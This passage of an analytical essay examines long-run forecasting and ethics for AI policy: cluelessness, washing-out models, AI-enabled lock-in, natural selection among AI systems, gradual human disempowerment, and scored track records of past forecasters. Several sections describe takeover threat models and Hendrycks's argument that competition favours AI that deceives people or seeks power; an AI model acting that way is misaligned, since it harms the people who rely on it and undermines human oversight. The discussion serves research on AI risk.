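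The number of people whose existence depends on the action grows with each generation, which undermines some philosophers' hope that these effects shrink with time. Greaves argues that random good and bad effects also rarely cancel out. Others have hoped that they do, and she reads Tyler Cowen as relying on this in a 2006 paper, at least for large actions. If a gambler wins £1 for every head and loses £1 for every tail, she will end up, on average, about £8 from where she started after 100 tosses, and about £80 after 10,000. The unforeseen effects of helping the old woman will therefore probably outweigh the help itself, and nobody can be much more than 50 per cent confident that helping her made history go better.

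Greaves still thinks this is no reason to walk past. People choose by expected value, the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Helping the woman could lead to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, but walking past is equally likely to do so. These possibilities cancel out in the comparison, leaving only the foreseeable benefit of helping. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness.

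Lenman objects that this reasoning treats possibilities as equally likely just because we have no reason to prefer one. As the earlier example of house fires and front doors showed, that rule gives contradictory answers depending on how we divide the possibilities. Greaves accepts that the general rule fails but thinks some uses of it are sound. We would all give a coin we knew nothing about an even chance of landing heads. The dictator stories are also exact mirror images, so any finer division of one can be matched in the other, and the two stay equally likely. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a later discussion note, argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a more serious problem than she believes. But if that means nobody has good reason to help an old woman across the road, many people would keep helping and doubt the argument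 instead.

### Reasons that do not cancel

Greaves is much more worried by what she calls complex cluelessness. In these cases, there are reasons to think that one action's unforeseen effects would tend to be better than another's, other reasons to think they would tend to be worse, and no clear way to weigh the two. One of her examples is a charity that gives out bednets to prevent malaria. Saving children's lives changes population size, and people disagree about whether a larger population would be good. Foreign-funded health care might also make governments less inclined to provide their own. These arguments aren't matched by equal and opposite ones, so they don't cancel out.

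A rule imposing Amodei's 90-day wait between models would raise both kinds of problem. It would change when engineers go home, and so which children they have, but these effects are equally likely to be good or bad. It would also have systematic effects, since researchers would gain time to find faults, but careless rivals might gain ground and power might become more concentrated. Nobody has reason to assume these systematic effects are equal in size.

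Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent without the rule. On an optimistic view, the rule cuts it to 8 per cent by giving researchers more time. On a pessimistic view, the rule raises it to 11 per cent by helping careless rivals. The rule then lowers the overall risk if the optimistic view has more than a one-in-three chance of being right. But the evidence might support putting that chance anywhere from 20 to 60 per cent. At 20 per cent, the rule would add 0.4 percentage points to the risk, and at 60 per cent it would remove 0.8.

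Greaves suggests that a rational person in this position might have to keep the whole range of estimates instead of settling on one. The rule would then be better on some of her estimates and worse on others. On one theory, she may choose any option unless some alternative is better on every estimate, so she could toss a coin. Greaves doubts that this captures the difficulty. Someone choosing between two equally good meals can happily toss a coin, but a legislator who tossed one to decide on the 90-day rule would still fear that she had chosen the much worse option. Greaves tentatively prefers the view that there may be no fact about which choice is permissible.

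She also points out that people choose careers, have children and decide whether to go to war while similarly clueless about the long-run effects, usually without being paralysed. Nor does cluelessness favour doing nothing. A government that rejects the 90-day rule, or a company that goes ahead with a new model, is taking an action whose long-run effects are just as hard to weigh.

### Predictable holes on a windy green

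In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) reply that some long-run effects are predictable. They imagine a golf ball on a windy putting green. Nobody can predict where the wind will roll it, but if it falls into a hole it will stay there. Human extinction would be permanent in the same way. Someone who makes extinction less likely can therefore improve the long-run future without predicting what else will happen in it.

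Greaves and colleagues cite an estimate that a $20 billion system for deflecting asteroids could halve a one-in-a-million chance of extinction this century. They put the expected number of future people at 100 trillion or more, so the system would save the equivalent of 50 million lives, at $400 each. They similarly calculate that if £1 billion of grants cut the chance of an AI catastrophe by 0.001 per cent, a £10,000 donation would do as much good as saving 10,000 lives.

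The reply works when people know how an action affects the chance of extinction. The effect is fairly clear for deflecting asteroids, though even there Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in 1994 that a machine able to push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. It is much less clear for AI. In 2021 Greaves and colleagues cited OpenAI's work as an attempt to align AI with the right values. Nielsen may be wrong to doubt that work, but knowing that extinction would be terrible didn't settle whether OpenAI would help to prevent it.

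Still, people can learn more about the 90-day rule than about all of future history. Officials could check whether rivals were catching up during each wait. They could also weaken the arguments against the rule, for example by getting rivals to adopt it too or by giving it an expiry date. Someone who mainly wants people in 2101 to be alive and free can set aside most of the distant consequences that trouble Lenman.

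### Effects that wash out

A policy that does good at first may make no difference by 2101. If a country sets up an AI inspectorate in 2027, a later government might abolish it, or a new kind of AI might make its tests useless. An effect washes out when later events override it in this way.

Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023) models this problem. Longtermism is the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on how our actions might affect the far future. The model assumes that each year brings the same small chance of an event that wipes out the difference an action made. If such events occur at an average rate of r a year, the chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt). The same calculation works over shorter periods. If an effect has a chance h of being overridden each year, it lasts n years with probability (1 − h)^n.

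| Yearly chance of being overridden | Time until half of effects are gone | Effects left after 75 years | Effects left after 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 693 years | 93% | 37% |
| 1% | 69 years | 47% | 0.004% |
| 5% | 14 years | 2% | Almost none |

National constitutions give some idea of how long laws that are hard to repeal last. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton found in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009) that constitutions written since 1789 have typically lasted about nineteen years. If half of those remaining disappear every nineteen years, only about 6 or 7 per cent last seventy-five. Their effects fade more slowly than that, because new constitutions often copy old ones, but a planner still shouldn't assume that an AI law will last until 2101 just because it is hard to repeal.

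An effect can also disappear while the law that caused it remains in force. If the country would have set up its inspectorate in 2040 anyway, founding it in 2027 made only thirteen years' difference. Suppose that each year there is a 0.5 per cent chance that the inspectorate is abolished and a 1 per cent chance that the country would have created it anyway. The chance that the early start still makes a difference in 2101 is then only about 32 per cent.

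Uncertainty about the rate makes lasting effects more likely than the average rate suggests. Suppose a planner thinks the three rates in the table are equally likely. She should average their survival figures, which gives 47 per cent of effects remaining after seventy-five years. Averaging the rates instead gives about 2 per cent a year, which would leave only 21 per cent. Over longer periods, nearly all of the expected survival comes from the possibility that society is very stable.

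AI may instead make effects fade faster. The rates above are per calendar year, but laws often become obsolete because the world changes, and AI could speed up that change. In the earlier example, one decade at ten times the usual pace put 165 years' worth of progress into the period before 2101. If 1 per cent of effects were lost with each year's worth of progress, only 19 per cent would remain, rather than 47 per cent.

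### Seventy-five years and a million years

Tarsney himself considers far longer periods, and his far future begins a thousand years from now. He compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would produce about 10,000 years of healthy life. Work on preventing extinction would, on a deliberately pessimistic estimate, raise the chance of humanity surviving the next thousand years by two in a hundred trillion.

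If people never leave the solar system, the value of preventing extinction is p × v × (1 − e^(−rT)) / r, where p is the change in the chance of survival, v is the value of civilisation each year, r is the yearly rate of overriding events, and T is how many years the solar system stays habitable. When overriding events are common, this is roughly p × v / r, so halving their rate doubles the value of the work. On Tarsney's figures, preventing extinction does more good than public health only if these events happen less than about once in 80 million years. If people settle other stars, the amount at stake grows roughly with the cube of time, and the threshold becomes about once in 7,400 years.

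These limits depend heavily on guesses. Tarsney shows that a less pessimistic p and a civilisation a hundred times as valuable would relax the solar-system limit to about once in 170 years. He also shows that preventing extinction can be better than public health even if space settlement is unlikely. For someone who gives settlement a one-in-a-thousand chance, and a similar chance to civilisation then being very stable, preventing extinction would be about 47 times as good. But nearly all of that value would come from a one-in-a-million scenario, and many people doubt that such small probabilities should decide how to spend money. Tarsney concludes that washing out is a serious but not fatal problem for longtermism.

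The risk that something will override an effect is a much smaller problem for someone planning for 2101. An effect has an even chance of lasting seventy-five years if the yearly chance of its being overridden is about 0.9 per cent. For an even chance of lasting a million years, that yearly chance would have to be about one in 1.4 million. At 0.1 per cent a year, 93 per cent of effects would last until 2101, but the chance of one lasting a million years would have more than 400 zeros after the decimal point. Someone who dismisses every claim about the distant future can therefore still have good reason to care what an AI law will do for her grandchildren.

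Tarsney expects the effects of reforming institutions and values to fade faster than those of preventing extinction, since people can more easily undo reforms or achieve them later. Even extinction might not end civilisation for good. MacAskill thinks that if most other mammals survived, another species on Earth would more likely than not develop a civilisation eventually. But none would do so by 2101, so extinction would be permanent over those seventy-five years.

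### How AI could make effects last

These calculations assume that later events will keep overriding earlier ones. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that AI could end this. He compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball bounces unpredictably before settling into a slot.

He takes his definition of lock-in from *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can. Under the paper's definition, a feature of the world locks in when notable uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run falls sharply. The feature can still change. If either America or China could come to dominate the world, the winner might rewrite its laws many times, but its victory would still have ruled out many futures.

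Finnveden and colleagues explain how a dominant government could use AI to make a constitution last. It would first train an AI system to understand the constitution and to have the goal of enforcing it. It would then either let that system run the country or build all police and military AI to obey the constitution and defer to the system in disputes. The police AI would also watch for anyone trying to build disloyal forces. The government would store copies of the system in several places so that no single attack could destroy them all. As the enforcing systems learned and changed, the government would reload an original copy to check that their goals had stayed the same. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

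This scheme would guard against many of the ways constitutions have failed. Founders die, judges reinterpret what they wrote, and soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. Two rival countries could enforce a treaty in the same way if each could verify that the other's police and military AI was loyal to the treaty.

MacAskill describes several other ways people could gain more lasting control. A ruler who never died could stay in power indefinitely. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind into computers, he could have filled the army, the police and the Politburo with copies of himself. A government might design new AI beings, and perhaps children, to share its values, so that it would not need to spy on them. Individuals might alter their own minds so that no evidence could ever change their religious or political beliefs.

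Other changes would remove the shocks that used to topple rulers. Inventions often upset the balance of power, but that would stop once people had invented nearly everything possible. A world government would have no foreign enemies. If defending a star system were much easier than attacking one, whoever settled it first could keep it.

A government wouldn't need all of this at once. MacAskill imagines a world government that can secure its power for ten years, uses that time to secure another twenty, and then another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The three periods total seventy years, so a government that began in 2031 would secure its power until 2101.

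A government isn't guaranteed to last for ever even if each period is twice as long as the one before. If it had a 10 per cent chance of falling in each period, it would have a 73 per cent chance of surviving the first three periods and a 35 per cent chance of surviving the first ten, which would span more than 10,000 years. Its chance of surviving for ever would be zero. If its chance of falling instead halved each period, from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5, it would have about an 81 per cent chance of never falling. Permanent lock-in therefore requires a government to keep getting better at avoiding collapse, but lock-in until 2101 requires much less.

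MacAskill isn't confident that any of this will happen. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he put the chance of an intelligence explosion starting within ten years at more than one in three. He also estimated that the variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century, mostly because of events other than extinction or an AI takeover. That would shrink the standard deviation, a more intuitive measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread, by only about 18 per cent. His estimate is a personal judgement, not the result of a model, and even if it is right, most of the uncertainty would remain.

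### Lasting effects that nobody chose

Lock-in is a counterexample to the claim that all effects fade with time, but it doesn't show that anyone can control which effects last. When a gambler bets £100 on a coin toss, the result is uncertain until the coin lands and fixed afterwards, but nobody chose it. An accident or a war could fix the value of the future in the same way.

A government that tried to lock in a constitution might lock in something it didn't intend. It would first have to align the enforcing system, and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably with a system far more capable than people. Reloading the original copy of the system would show whether later systems had drifted from its goals, but not whether those goals were wrong to begin with, and if they were, each check would preserve the mistake. The original system would also have to apply the constitution to situations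 its drafters never imagined.

History gives little reason to trust the people most eager to lock in their vision of society. Hitler and Pol Pot, two of MacAskill's examples of rulers who tried to crush their opponents, held power for twelve years and less than four before foreign armies removed them. Elizabeth I punished people for missing Anglican services, but today most people in England rarely attend one. The crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, did achieve its purpose, since Catharism had disappeared from Europe by 1350. These cases suggest that people find it easier to destroy something permanently than to make a society of their own design last. MacAskill could reply that AI would remove the obstacles that stopped earlier rulers, but that would help bad rulers as well as good ones.

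Tarsney also worries that something can persist without remaining good. A civilisation might last for millions of years while drifting between good and bad governments, so that ensuring its survival would have little value on average. Even within a lifetime, a law that requires a human to approve every medical decision might save lives in 2030 but cause deaths in 2080.

People who want to keep the future correctable, such as MacAskill, therefore have more reason to prevent lock-in than to choose what to lock in. Prevention requires less foresight, because someone can oppose giving one ruler command of every soldier without knowing what that ruler would do. But it has to work every time, because a single successful takeover could be permanent. If the chance of a permanent takeover were 1 per cent a year, the chance of one by 2101 would be about 53 per cent.

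### Selection among rivals

The argument from competition is that long-run outcomes depend less on anyone's intentions than on which companies, countries and AI systems outgrow the others. The economist Robin Hanson explores an extreme case in *The Age of Em* (2016), where companies can copy human minds into computers. As long as a copy earns more than it costs to run, somebody has a reason to make another, so wages fall to roughly the cost of running one, even if nobody wants them to. In the essay *This Is the Dream Time* (2009), Hanson argued that people today are unusually free to live in ways that don't help them compete, and that this freedom probably won't last.

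Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, applies the idea of natural selection to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection can occur without genes, as long as things vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread more than others. AI meets these conditions because companies build many models, base new ones on their successes and drop those that customers don't want. A company that lets its AI act without waiting for human approval may work faster than its competitors and force them to do the same. Hendrycks fears that this competition will favour systems that deceive people or seek power whenever doing so gives them an advantage.

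A small difference in growth rates can decide which companies dominate a market after seventy-five years. Suppose that careful companies have 90 per cent of a market and grow by 20 per cent a year, while careless ones have the rest and grow by 30 per cent. The careless companies will have half the market after about twenty-seven years and 98 per cent of it after seventy-five. This can happen without any company changing its policy, and even if most of them sincerely wanted AI to be safe.

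Selection doesn't always favour selfishness, though. Wolves that could live alongside people gave rise to dogs, which now far outnumber wolves. Companies likewise have reason to build AI that customers trust, since an assistant that lied to its users would sell badly if they found out. Hendrycks's argument is most convincing where customers can't detect the bad behaviour, or where they benefit from it and it harms other people. It also gets stronger if people lose influence over which systems spread.

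### Losing influence without a decision

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that even incremental progress in AI could erode people's influence over the economy, culture and government, until the loss became an existential catastrophe. This could happen without any AI system rebelling or any single breakthrough.

Some researchers think companies and governments serve people partly because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did most of the work, a government could raise most of its revenue from a few AI companies and rely on machines to keep order. Some political scientists argue that oil wealth already makes governments less answerable to their citizens in a similar way, though others dispute how strong this effect is. People's losses of influence over companies and governments could also reinforce one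 another. Companies that no longer needed workers could spend more on lobbying, and the resulting laws might make it even easier to replace people.

Each step could be sensible for the person who takes it. A manager who refused to replace her accountants with cheaper AI might lose her business to a competitor who switched. A minister who refused AI advice might make worse decisions than his rivals abroad. Nobody would have to decide that people should stop running the world, so there might never be a single decision for the public to protest.

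*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one version of this case, in which AI becomes capable enough for widespread use, displaces people from paid work and leaves them unable to afford what they need to live. In theory, a government could easily interrupt this sequence by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. The payments would reduce poverty, but they wouldn't be enough to keep people in control, because people would depend on a government that no longer depended on them.

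Gradual scenarios also assume that AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose power. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points this out in a critical examination of two such scenarios. The assumption is far from certain, because people who lost their jobs would still have votes for a while, and they could strike, riot or elect a government that restricted AI. Slower change would give them more time to organise. But a slow decline is hard to notice, and they would need to notice it while governments still needed their votes and labour.

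### When coordination changes what wins

Kulveit and colleagues don't think the outcome is inevitable. They call for more research, international coordination, regulation and efforts to strengthen people's influence. Coordination can work because competition favours whatever the rules make profitable. Suppose a regulator in the market example fined careless companies enough to cut their annual growth from 30 per cent to 18. After seventy-five years, they would have about 3 per cent of the market instead of 98, even if the people running them were no more conscientious.

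Such a rule works only if inspectors can tell careless companies from careful ones. Otherwise, companies will compete to look careful. The penalty must also exceed what a company gains by being careless, which becomes harder to ensure as AI grows more valuable. Finally, the regulator must be able to resist pressure from the companies competing under the rule, because those that profit from weak rules can spend some of their profits on weakening them further.

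Competition among countries is harder to control because no regulator stands above them. A reader of MacAskill's summary asked whether natural selection would continue among immortal rulers or AI-run institutions with conflicting values. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill suggests that this selection could slow or stop if one power dominated the rest, if rivals signed treaties they could verify, or if defence became so much easier than attack that nobody could conquer anyone else.

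Verifiable treaties look like the best of these, because they would let countries keep their independence while removing the advantage of being careless. A single dominant power would end the competition, but it might also become the permanent dictatorship that people who worry about lock-in most want to avoid. MacAskill thinks that people who seize such power are more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic. Strong defences would protect tyrants as well as small countries. They would also prevent only conquest, so a country that kept people in charge of its economy could still fall steadily behind one that didn't.

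A treaty also has to cover every serious competitor, or be able to stop outsiders before they grow. If careless developers outside an agreement started with 1 per cent of the market and grew by 30 per cent a year while everyone else grew by 20, they would have half the market after about fifty-seven years, which would give governments decades to respond. If AI let them grow by 70 per cent a year and everyone else still grew by 20, governments would have about thirteen years.

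## How well past forecasters foresaw technological change

Cowen argues that nobody at the start of printing or the fossil-fuel era foresaw where it would lead. But two famous failures can't show how often people get the long run right. A fairer test is to collect forecasts that people wrote down decades ago, both right and wrong, and compare them with what happened. Several researchers have done this, and much of their disagreement is about how to score the forecasts.

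### Why old forecasts are hard to score

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for evidence about forecasts of ten years or more, because Open Philanthropy makes such forecasts when deciding on grants. He searched for earlier studies, considered scoring some old forecasts himself, and commissioned a new study, but found it hard to learn much from any of these.

Many old forecasts are too vague to score. In 1964, forecasters expected a central data storage facility "with wide access" to be in use sometime between 1971 and 1991. They were right if "wide access" means thousands of people, but wrong if it means billions. Numerical forecasts can be ambiguous too. A 1977 forecast, which Muehlhauser counts as precise, put the average fuel economy of American cars in 2000 at 27 to 29 miles per gallon. New cars sold that year averaged about 28.5 in official tests,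 but all cars on the road averaged about 22.

Sometimes nobody kept the records needed to check a forecast. One forecast from 1980 was that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000. The researchers Muehlhauser commissioned found two sources, but neither had a figure for 2000, so they had to estimate it from the surrounding years.

Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, so it is hard to tell how well they judged their own knowledge. A person who gave each of her predictions a 90 per cent chance was overconfident if only half came true, and should have given each about 50 per cent. Words such as "likely" are too vague to show this, because people use them for very different probabilities.

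Finally, a high score may only mean that the questions were easy. Anyone can correctly predict that the world will still have more than five billion people in ten years. To measure skill, a researcher needs to compare the forecaster's score with that of a simple method, such as extending the existing trend or polling educated people at the time. Hardly anybody took such polls, so a comparison with one is rarely possible.

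Muehlhauser knew of no study that scored a large, varied set of forecasts of ten years or more and avoided these problems. The studies below each avoid some of them. These studies mostly cover 25 to 50 years, so applying their results to 2101 requires extrapolation.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In *The Year 2000* (1967), the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely before the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?" About 45 per cent of the forecasts received an average rating of "Okay" or better, which he counted as accurate.

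The panel's best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication, widespread use of computers in business, and satellites broadcasting directly to people's homes. It gave its worst ratings to human hibernation, cheap defences against ballistic missiles, and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. Albright sorted the list into nine fields. About 80 per cent of the forecasts in computing and communications were accurate, compared with fewer than half in every other field.

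A likely reason is that computing already had a trend to extend. Gordon Moore had pointed out in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. Kahn and Wiener's computing forecasts only required that chips keep improving and that businesses want what the chips could do. Human hibernation had no such trend in 1967, because nobody had yet achieved it even briefly.

The 45 per cent figure is less reliable than it seems, because the eight experts differed greatly in how many of the innovations they thought had happened, and some forecasts, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit", could be read in many ways. Averaging the ratings also hides disagreement. A forecast that four experts rated "Bingo" and four rated "Not Yet" would count as accurate, although half the panel thought it hadn't happened.

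Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to arrive on time. He points out that they listed 25 less likely innovations separately, and were prepared to give some of those odds of five to one. But Kahn and Wiener denied trying to predict any particular aspect of the future, so he may be reading them too literally. Even so, anyone who relied on their list would have prepared for about 55 innovations that didn't come in time.

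### Three science-fiction writers

Cowen asked how well past thinkers had predicted the future, and warned against choosing people who are famous for having been right. Karnofsky took up the question in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" science-fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century, because people admired them for their stories rather than the accuracy of their forecasts. He paid Arb Research, a consultancy, to score the predictions in their essays, books and interviews.

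Arb gathered 475 files, about a third of the three men's nonfiction, and left out their fiction. Its researchers and contractors marked each prediction as right or wrong, with a third category for ambiguous predictions and near misses. They also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (not suggested by any trend). Most predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually gave them the average time span of the same author's dated predictions. Arb offered readers $5 for each error they found in its spreadsheet and has since corrected some scores, so its current figures may differ slightly from Karnofsky's.

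The table shows what share of predictions made at least thirty years ahead came true. The third and fifth rows are calculated from Karnofsky's counts.

| | Asimov | Clarke | Heinlein |
|---|---|---|---|
| All predictions | 44% (23 of 52) | 47% (129 of 277) | 32% (19 of 60) |
| What technology could do | 73% (11 of 15) | 51% (85 of 167) | 41% (14 of 34) |
| Technology's effects on the economy or culture | 32% (12 of 37) | 40% (44 of 110) | 19% (5 of 26) |
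| Difficult predictions (4 or 5) | 48% (10 of 21) | 58% (14 of 24) | 6% (1 of 17) |
| All, with ambiguous cases and near misses counted as wrong | 35% (23 of 66) | 40% (129 of 325) | 28% (19 of 67) |

Karnofsky calls this record "fine". He is most impressed by Asimov, who wrote in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, though people would be planning a manned expedition. But Asimov also expected ground vehicles to float a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky found Clarke's successes less surprising, and many of Heinlein's either hard to interpret or obvious, such as the absence of time travel. Leech (2022), summarizing the results for Arb in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, writes that the three writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

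Karnofsky's larger purpose is to defend forecasts about transformative AI. He argues that the three writers were mostly guessing in passing, whereas people who forecast AI today survey experts, weigh objections and state probabilities. He would take modern forecasts seriously even if they were no better than Asimov's or Heinlein's. It is reasonable to use forecasts of that quality to decide whether to prepare for a danger, but not to build a policy around one detailed scenario.

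### Why a stricter scorer gets 7 per cent

The inventor Ray Kurzweil is probably the best-known technology forecaster alive, and estimates of his accuracy vary widely. He has claimed that 86 per cent of his predictions came true or nearly did. Karnofsky cites two outside reviews of predictions Kurzweil made in 1999. Of the predictions for 2009, reviewers judged about as many true or weakly true as false or weakly false. Of those for 2019, they judged almost three times as many false as true. A stricter scorer took a list of 59 Kurzweil predictions from Wikipedia, read each as written, and judged 4 of them correct, or 7 per cent. By the same method, the physicist Michio Kaku scored 3 per cent.

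Part of the gap arises because the stricter scorer counts near misses as misses. But counting them that way in Arb's results lowers Clarke's score only from 47 to 40 per cent, so most of the gap must have other causes.

Scorers also disagree about what a prediction means and whether a statement counts as a prediction at all. Clarke said in 1964 that, perhaps within fifty years, a person could conduct business from Tahiti or Bali just as well as from London. Karnofsky accepts this as correct by assuming that Clarke meant a business call, but a literal reader could object that many jobs are still done better in London. Arb counted as correct some statements that something "may well" happen, which a stricter scorer would exclude because nothing could prove them false.

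The choice of forecasters matters at least as much. The low-scoring forecasters came from a Wikipedia list of futurists, several of whom built their reputations on bold claims. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to human life expectancy every year. Clarke wrote a lot about the details of rocketry, which he knew well, and many of his correct predictions amounted to saying that progress would be unexciting.

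It is fair to make some allowance for a bold forecaster, but only if her bold predictions were the ones that came true. Suppose she makes fifty predictions that everybody already expects and fifty bold ones. If forty of the safe predictions come true and none of the bold ones do, she scores 40 per cent but has told people nothing new. The stricter scorer found that Kurzweil's few successes were mostly safe predictions. Arb's difficulty ratings are meant to account for this. On the difficult questions, Asimov and Clarke got about half right, while Heinlein got almost everything wrong.

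The stricter scorer had more praise for people who knew one field thoroughly. A software engineer got about half of nine predictions about computing right, and Microsoft executives in the 1990s saw that the web browser could become more important than the operating system. But those forecasts mostly looked five or ten years ahead, and the scorer picked these people from memory because they had done well, so Cowen's warning applies to them.

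Even scorers using the same rules disagree. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model find and score the predictions in one of Asimov's articles. Ten matched predictions that Arb had scored, and the model gave seven of those the same mark as Arb did. Spicer had already adjusted his instructions to the model to bring its marks closer to Arb's, so two independent scorers might agree less often.

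Karnofsky and his critics are partly answering different questions. A city that wanted to know whether to lay more telephone cable in 1964 would have done well to listen to Clarke, even if his details were loose. An investor who needs to know whether a particular product will exist by a particular year should use the strict score. Neither score counts the inventions that forecasters missed. A forecaster who never thought of the internet could still have a hit rate of 100 per cent if everything she did predict came true.

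### Twenty-five-year forecasts with probabilities

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has come closest to a proper test. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he scored many political and economic forecasts, mostly one to five years ahead, and found that experts struggled to beat simple extrapolation. He later wrote that there was no evidence anyone could predict more than the obvious about politics or economics ten years ahead. But he had also asked a few questions about the next 25 years, and in 2022 he could score the answers.

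*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, describes the results of two forecasting exercises. In 1988, 13 forecasters, including four experts on nuclear proliferation, estimated how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power and carry out a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 forecasters answered similar questions about 21 candidates and also considered 40 cases in which a country's borders might change through secession, force or negotiation. The 1997 group included eleven experts on nuclear proliferation and nine on borders.

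India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. Because Tetlock and colleagues asked about some countries twice, these three account for five positive outcomes out of 42, or 12 per cent. Borders changed in 9 of the 40 cases, or 23 per cent, including those of Sudan, Serbia and Ukraine.

Tetlock and colleagues used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. Someone who gives an event a 90 per cent chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The 25-year scores were:

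| | Nuclear proliferation | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Other forecasters | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| The average rate of change, applied to every case | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| "Nothing will change" | 0.12 | 0.23 |

Both groups beat the simple methods. The method in the third row had an unfair advantage because it used a rate of change that nobody could have known beforehand. Experts did much better than other forecasters on nuclear weapons. On average, they gave countries that later became declared nuclear powers a 72 per cent chance of doing so, and gave those that didn't a 9 per cent chance. The other forecasters gave 52 and 13 per cent. Expertise made no difference to forecasts about borders.

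The political scientist Etel Solingen suggests that the non-experts assumed, as people did in Kennedy's time, that a country with a nuclear-armed enemy would want its own bomb, and that they paid too little attention to domestic politics and sanctions. The average forecasts fit this explanation fairly well. Non-experts gave Saudi Arabia a 14 per cent chance and Taiwan 7 per cent, while experts gave them 6 and 1 per cent.

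The success still rests on three countries, and one of them, India, was easy to predict because it had already set off a nuclear device in 1974. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, so 65 per cent of their answers were zero. The experts also gave Iran a 52 per cent chance of becoming a nuclear power, and nobody knows how close it came. Counting Iran as a nuclear power would not have removed the experts' advantage. On a separate question, they thought nuclear war less likely than the other forecasters did, so a war would have hurt their record.

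### What it means to rank cases correctly

A forecaster can be good at ranking likely cases above unlikely ones but bad at assigning probabilities to them. Researchers measure ranking skill with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the forecaster rated a randomly chosen case that happened as likelier than a randomly chosen case that didn't, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

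For example, suppose a forecaster gave chances of 70 and 30 per cent to two countries that built a bomb, and 40, 10 and 0 per cent to three that didn't. Matching each country that built a bomb with each that didn't gives six pairs. She gave the higher chance to the country that built a bomb in every pair except the one with chances of 30 and 40 per cent, so her AUC is five-sixths, or about 0.83.

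In a follow-up article, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues report that the proliferation experts' AUC was 0.98 for five-year forecasts and 0.97 for 25-year ones, while other forecasters' AUC fell from 0.93 to 0.89. For borders, both groups' AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.75. This means that in 25-year forecasts, they ranked a border case where the event happened above one where it didn't about three times out of four.

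But a good ranking doesn't mean the probabilities were right. If someone had given a 2 per cent chance to every country that got nuclear weapons and 1 per cent to every other, her AUC would have been a perfect 1, even though she would have told a government it had little to worry about.

Tetlock and colleagues discuss the political scientist Daniel Treisman's explanation for why experts did better on nuclear weapons than on borders. Building a bomb requires a few things that specialists can list and look for, such as enriched uranium, engineers, money and leaders who think it worth building. Borders change for many unrelated reasons, so knowing how Sudan split would help little in forecasting changes to Ukraine's borders.

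### Why slow change makes an easy test

Tetlock and colleagues chose these subjects to give forecasters a chance of success. They looked for changes that were neither very rare nor common, occurring in 5 to 25 per cent of cases over 25 years. Somebody who predicted that no country would declare itself a nuclear power would have been right 88 per cent of the time. When things change this slowly, an expert's knowledge stays useful for decades. Tetlock and colleagues admit that they asked easy questions about a calm period.

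The researchers also supplied the list of countries, so a forecaster only had to judge Pakistan's chances. Someone forecasting technology has to think of an invention before she can give it a probability. Nobody would have known to ask the planner of 1951 about worldwide computer networks, though she might have given a sensible answer if asked.

The study also found that most forecasters who gave a case at least a 10 per cent chance in five years raised their estimate too little for longer periods, an error that grows with the length of the period. A constant risk of 10 per cent in every five years adds up to about 41 per cent over 25 years and 79 per cent over 75, but these forecasters seem to have stayed close to their first number. People thinking about 2101 could similarly dismiss a danger because it looks small in any one decade.

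In 1997 Tetlock also asked for the chance of nuclear war within a hundred years. The experts gave an average of 40 per cent and the other forecasters 42, and nobody can score every answer until 2097. The experts had done better over 25 years, but we can't learn much from that about the century as a whole, because both groups gave nearly the same answer.

### Population, warming and the end of cities

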